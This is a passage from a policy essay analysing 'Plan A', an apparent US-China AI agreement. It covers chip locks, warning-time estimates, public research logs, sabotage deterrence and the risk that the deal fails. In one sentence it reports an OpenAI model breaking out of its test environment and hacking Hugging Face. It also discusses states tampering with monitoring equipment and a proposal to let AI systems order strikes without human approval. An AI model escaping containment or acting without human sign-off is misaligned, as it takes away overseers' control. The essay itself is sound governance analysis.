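A reader of Forethought's article objects that more chips cannot speed up everything. An experiment that needs a week to give a result will still take a week. If 30 days of the original year consist of such waiting, the explosion would take about 43 days in 2033 and 31 days in 2040, and it could not take less than 30 days however many chips the defector had. The five-for-ten rule allows for some waste, but it assumes the same waste at every scale, while fixed delays matter more as everything else gets faster. This is probably the largest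 uncertainty in the estimate. It makes the 2040 figure much less reliable than the 2033 figure, because the 2040 figure applies the rule across a ten-thousandfold increase.

### A warning budget

These times can serve as T in the formula for usable warning, T − (D + A + R). The table compares three invented responses. In the slow one, rivals take 7 days to detect the breach (D), 14 days to attribute it and decide what to do (A), and 30 days to make the response work (R). In the fast one, these steps take 1 day, 2 days and 1 day. In the very fast one, they take 1 hour, 6 hours and 1 hour. For now, the comparison assumes that the chips are already unlocked and that nothing in the research has to wait.

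| Total delay | Warning in 2030 | Warning in 2033 | Warning in 2040 | Warning falls to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 days | +314 days | −36 days | −50 days | Autumn 2031 |
| 4 days | +361 days | +11 days | −3 days | Start of 2034 |
| 8 hours | Nearly a year | +14 days | +6 hours | After 2040 |

The slow response would still be faster than that of the Security Council, which took 109 days to express concern about North Korea's seals. But it would already be too late less than two years into the deal. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns of the same problem in AI agreements generally. Monitors who detect a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied have provided, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning".

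Copying may cut the warning further. Davidson expects a defector to keep copying its latest methods and weights, the numbers that largely make up a trained model, out of the data centre, so it would have a head start even if rivals destroyed the chips halfway through. If a response stops mattering at the halfway point, a four-day delay uses up all the warning by about May 2033. Fixed delays in research would lengthen the warning. With the 30 days of waiting, the four-day response would leave 27 days of warning in 2040, though the slow response would already fail in 2033.

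The lock itself adds time only if the rival sees somebody breaking it. Suppose the leader needs 17 days to unlock its whole fleet, the rival notices on the first day, and each chip starts running as soon as it is unlocked. By the same rule, a fleet with a tenth of its chips unlocked runs the explosion at about a fifth of full speed. The explosion takes about 22 days instead of 15 in 2033, and a little over three days instead of 14 hours in 2040. The lock therefore gives the rival about an extra week in 2033 and between two and three extra days in 2040.

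The delay would be much less than 17 days, because a partly unlocked fleet is already dangerous. By 2040 a few per cent of the chips would have more computing power than the whole world had in 2030. A larger fleet would take the same workforce longer to unlock, but the scenario also has vast numbers of robots by then, which could presumably help.

In 2025 Aarne and Petrie doubted that a state could do anything decisive in the hours before others responded to a violation. Plan A's figures support them for the early years of a deal, when even an extreme race would take weeks or months. By the late 2030s their judgement looks unreliable, mainly because the plan itself would multiply the world's chips. And if a government needs four days to act, a race could take longer than a few hours and still finish first.

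### Detecting and disabling

Plan A relies on public research logs to cut the delays to hours. Data centres used for research would publish records of their work in real time, and foreign governments and competing companies could examine them. Ordinary customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers the logs to monthly visits by auditors, which would leave gaps and might miss dangerous training that looked like harmless safety research. A competitor's engineers would have the expertise and a motive to raise the alarm.

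Davidson doubts that this would work reliably against a determined state, which might tamper with the monitoring equipment, possibly after using millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. An incident in July 2026 gives this worry some support. According to Kokotajlo, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack the company Hugging Face. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment, but admits that engineers would need the same kind of help to strengthen it.

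Even if detection works, the rival has to disable the chips quickly. Because a race might last only 14 hours, licences would have to expire within an hour or two, which would make data centres in Mongolia very vulnerable to a broken connection.

A defector that had planned its breach would probably have disabled the locks already. Davidson also imagines the defector flying in troops to hold its data centres while the intelligence explosion finished, and suggests banning its forces from anywhere near the host country. Aarne and Petrie's worry about enforced agreements also applies to Plan A's keys, because a defector could stop signing its rival's licences. Putting data centres within the rival's reach partly remedies this.

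Davidson also considers a third power, a Europe that has caught up in AI and has some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's chips by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might prefer to join Europe in a race.

### Choosing to act

Davidson is most concerned that a rival would detect the breach and be able to stop it, but decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation, but here that same fear could protect the state that commits the breach. If the United States breaks the deal and China destroys American data centres, China can expect to lose its own, whereas both countries keep theirs if China does nothing.

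The reserves give China another reason to hesitate:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of computing power in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of the protected reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% |

China has more than half as much computing power as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards. The United States may also have copied its improved models to safety by then, so enforcing the deal would leave China racing from a worse position.

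Davidson thinks the rival would have to destroy the defector's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise the defector could rebuild quickly. In the scenario's later years, chip factories and robots make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that NVIDIA has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying most of the economy to be far greater.

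Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous but sees this as a strength. Governments would stop a rival's chips only to prevent something worse, such as another country's bid to take over the world, and would use ordinary diplomacy for lesser disputes. If the cost were low, tariff disputes would be enough for them to threaten it.

This leaves a gap when acting would not reduce the danger to China enough to justify losing its data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the data centres would do China 30 units of harm and losing its independence would do 100. China should then act only if this lowers its chance of losing its independence by more than 30 percentage points. If the Americans have already copied their best models, acting might lower that chance only from 60 to 40 per cent, which is not enough. The gap would widen every year as China's economy came to depend more on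 AI.

Kokotajlo concedes that such a case could arise. In his scenario, a new American president is enthusiastic about AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are not convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck the world economy. The United States calls their bluff and goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than today's race, since everyone would have had several years to examine the safety claims. That may be right, but the scenario implies that the tripwire would work only against breaches that looked catastrophic at the time.

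A one-sided lock would make it easier for China to withhold its signature. If the United States gave China a key to American chips and held none to Chinese ones, China could use its key without losing its own data centres in the same way, though the United States could still retaliate by other means. Mutual keys look fairer and would probably be easier for an American president to accept, but they give the key-holder more reason not to withhold its signature.

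### What a warned rival could do

Withholding the key and seizing the data centres are not a rival's only options. The times below are illustrative.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop signing licences | Hours | Does nothing to unlocked chips |
| Seize data centres in Mongolia or Canada | 1–3 days | The defector may defend them, or have copied its models |
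| Sabotage by computer attack | Hours if prepared, months if not | The defector may find and close the way in |
| Missile strikes on the defector's own territory | Hours | Could start a world war |
| Drop its own limits and race | Weeks | It starts behind, and its chips may need the defector's signature |
| Tariffs, technology controls, loss of market access | Months | Too slow for any race in the budget above except the one in 2030 |

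In a two-week race in 2033, a government could try any of the first four. By 2040 it would have time only for what it had already prepared, unless research delays slowed the defector.

"Mutual assured AI malfunction", proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is based on sabotage, which could range from quiet interference with training runs to attacks on data centres. They believe the leading powers are already in this position because they think sabotage is relatively easy. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* sets out the argument for encouraging it: if no country can build superintelligence alone without being sabotaged, all of them have to develop AI on terms the others will tolerate. On this view, governments should improve their ability to carry out sabotage and tell each other in advance what would provoke it.

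This kind of deterrence works without a treaty or a key, but only if rivals have time to find and interrupt the target. A foreign intelligence service has time to get inside a training project that takes a year, but it would already have to be inside to interrupt an intelligence explosion that takes two weeks. A chip lock could help by providing one of the agreed provocations. Rivals could announce that they would treat broken locks on more than, say, 1,000 chips as a bid for dominance, which would save some of the time needed to interpret the evidence.

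Misinterpretation could also cause false alarms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the plan, notes that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a launch, but nothing comparable would show that an intelligence explosion had begun. Governments would depend on experts who often disagree, and would have to judge correctly within days or hours.

Even with a very good detection system, most alarms could be false. Suppose the chance of a real violation is 7 per cent each year, the system catches every violation, and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000 each day. False alarms would occur about every 2.7 years, and only about one alarm in six would be real. Davidson suggests possibly letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove nearly all the time spent deciding, and with it the chance to notice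 a mistake.

Withholding a signature, unlike bombing, can be reversed, and this advantage could matter more than the time the keys add to a breach. A rival could stop signing before it investigates, then resume if the alarm was false. The other side would probably stop signing too, so both would lose a few days of computing, which is expensive but destroys nothing. Governments could therefore safely act on weaker evidence and would need less time to decide. The advantage disappears if the locks are already broken, though chips that kept running without a signature would be good evidence that the alarm was real.

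A government might also use the keys for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The same critic suggests that China could shut down everybody's chips if its economy relied on them less than America's did. The reserves create the opposite temptation for the United States, which would come out of a collapse further ahead. The critic also objects that Plan A offers no way to settle disputes short of destruction, except for the two presidents to argue. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even an unstructured deal would be better than the present situation.

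### How often the deal might fail

Plan A's team does not expect the deal to be especially durable. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one member puts the chance that it dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040 at around 50 per cent. Alexander mentions the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia as a precedent. They lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026.

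If the risk were the same every year, 50 per cent over ten years would mean about 7 per cent a year. The deal would have a 19 per cent chance of failing before 2033 and a 31 per cent chance of failing between then and 2040. More than three-fifths of the failures would therefore come in the later period, when an explosion might take two weeks or less. Not all of them would lead to a sudden race, and some would be gradual enough for governments to see coming. But in this simple version, the risk of collapse does not fall as the consequences get worse.

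The other main danger is a secret project using chips that the inspectors never found. The same team member gives about a 10 per cent chance that such a project would build AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Another member puts the risk at around 20 per cent, but counts any project that overtakes the deal or is on course to do so. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team's intuitions differed and that its modelling of secret projects is very uncertain.

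The plan's scaling rule somewhat supports the lower estimate. The team expects a secret project to have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. Under the rule, it would work about 11 times more slowly, so an explosion that would have taken those companies a year would take the secret project about 11 years. Alexander likewise reports an estimate of more than a decade. The plan's openness weakens this protection, because a secret project could use everyone else's published research. Foreign-held keys would not help, since chips that the inspectors never found would presumably have no working locks.

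Kokotajlo argues more generally that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the large open ones to need only a few months, because they have far more computing power. He concludes that someone who worries about hidden projects has even more reason to worry about a world with no deal.

### Fewer chips, or earlier warning

The warning shrinks mainly because the number of chips grows, so Davidson proposes limiting the chips. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, the racers would first have to build the additional chips, which takes far longer than switching them on. If computing power stayed at its 2030 level and better software made an explosion four times faster, the explosion would still take about 91 days, 40 more than the 51-day response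 needs.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers more chips for several reasons. Governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. New kinds of AI may also be harder to control than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips would let companies use safer methods that need perhaps ten times as much computing, and would support the economic growth the plan promises.

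Davidson accepts that software progress has risks but thinks it is the better place to start, because a government can add chips later much more easily than it can destroy chips that businesses depend on. This argument is hard to rebut if warning time is the main concern. Kokotajlo's case is stronger if the greater danger is that governments approve an unsafe system, which Kokotajlo worries about most.

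The other way to protect the warning is to start it earlier. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare very large training runs before they begin. The chips would produce records during the run, and a rival with doubts could demand a quick check. Consequences would begin with stricter inspections or suspended market access. The agreement would not limit what either country could build, and it would still depend on training remaining a good sign of capability. Daley notes that some models now improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

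Earlier warning requires more access, which reveals secrets. Records of chip use could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or which data centres do military work. Daley expects a cycle in which governments restrict the records to protect those secrets, the gaps create doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand still more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspections most. Plan A avoids part of this problem by making nearly all AI research public, but that would be a large concession for the country with the better research.

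Daley thinks both sides would want mutual warning if neither expected a short lead to become permanent, and if being surprised would hurt them more than secrecy would help them. If a large lead could be decisive, only the side that was behind would want the warning. Kokotajlo similarly guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. Plan A would also cut the US advantage in computing power over China from ten to one to less than two to one by 2040. A leader that accepted those terms would be much less able to break the locks openly and ignore the consequences, but it would first have to give up the lead that made its rivals want the locks.
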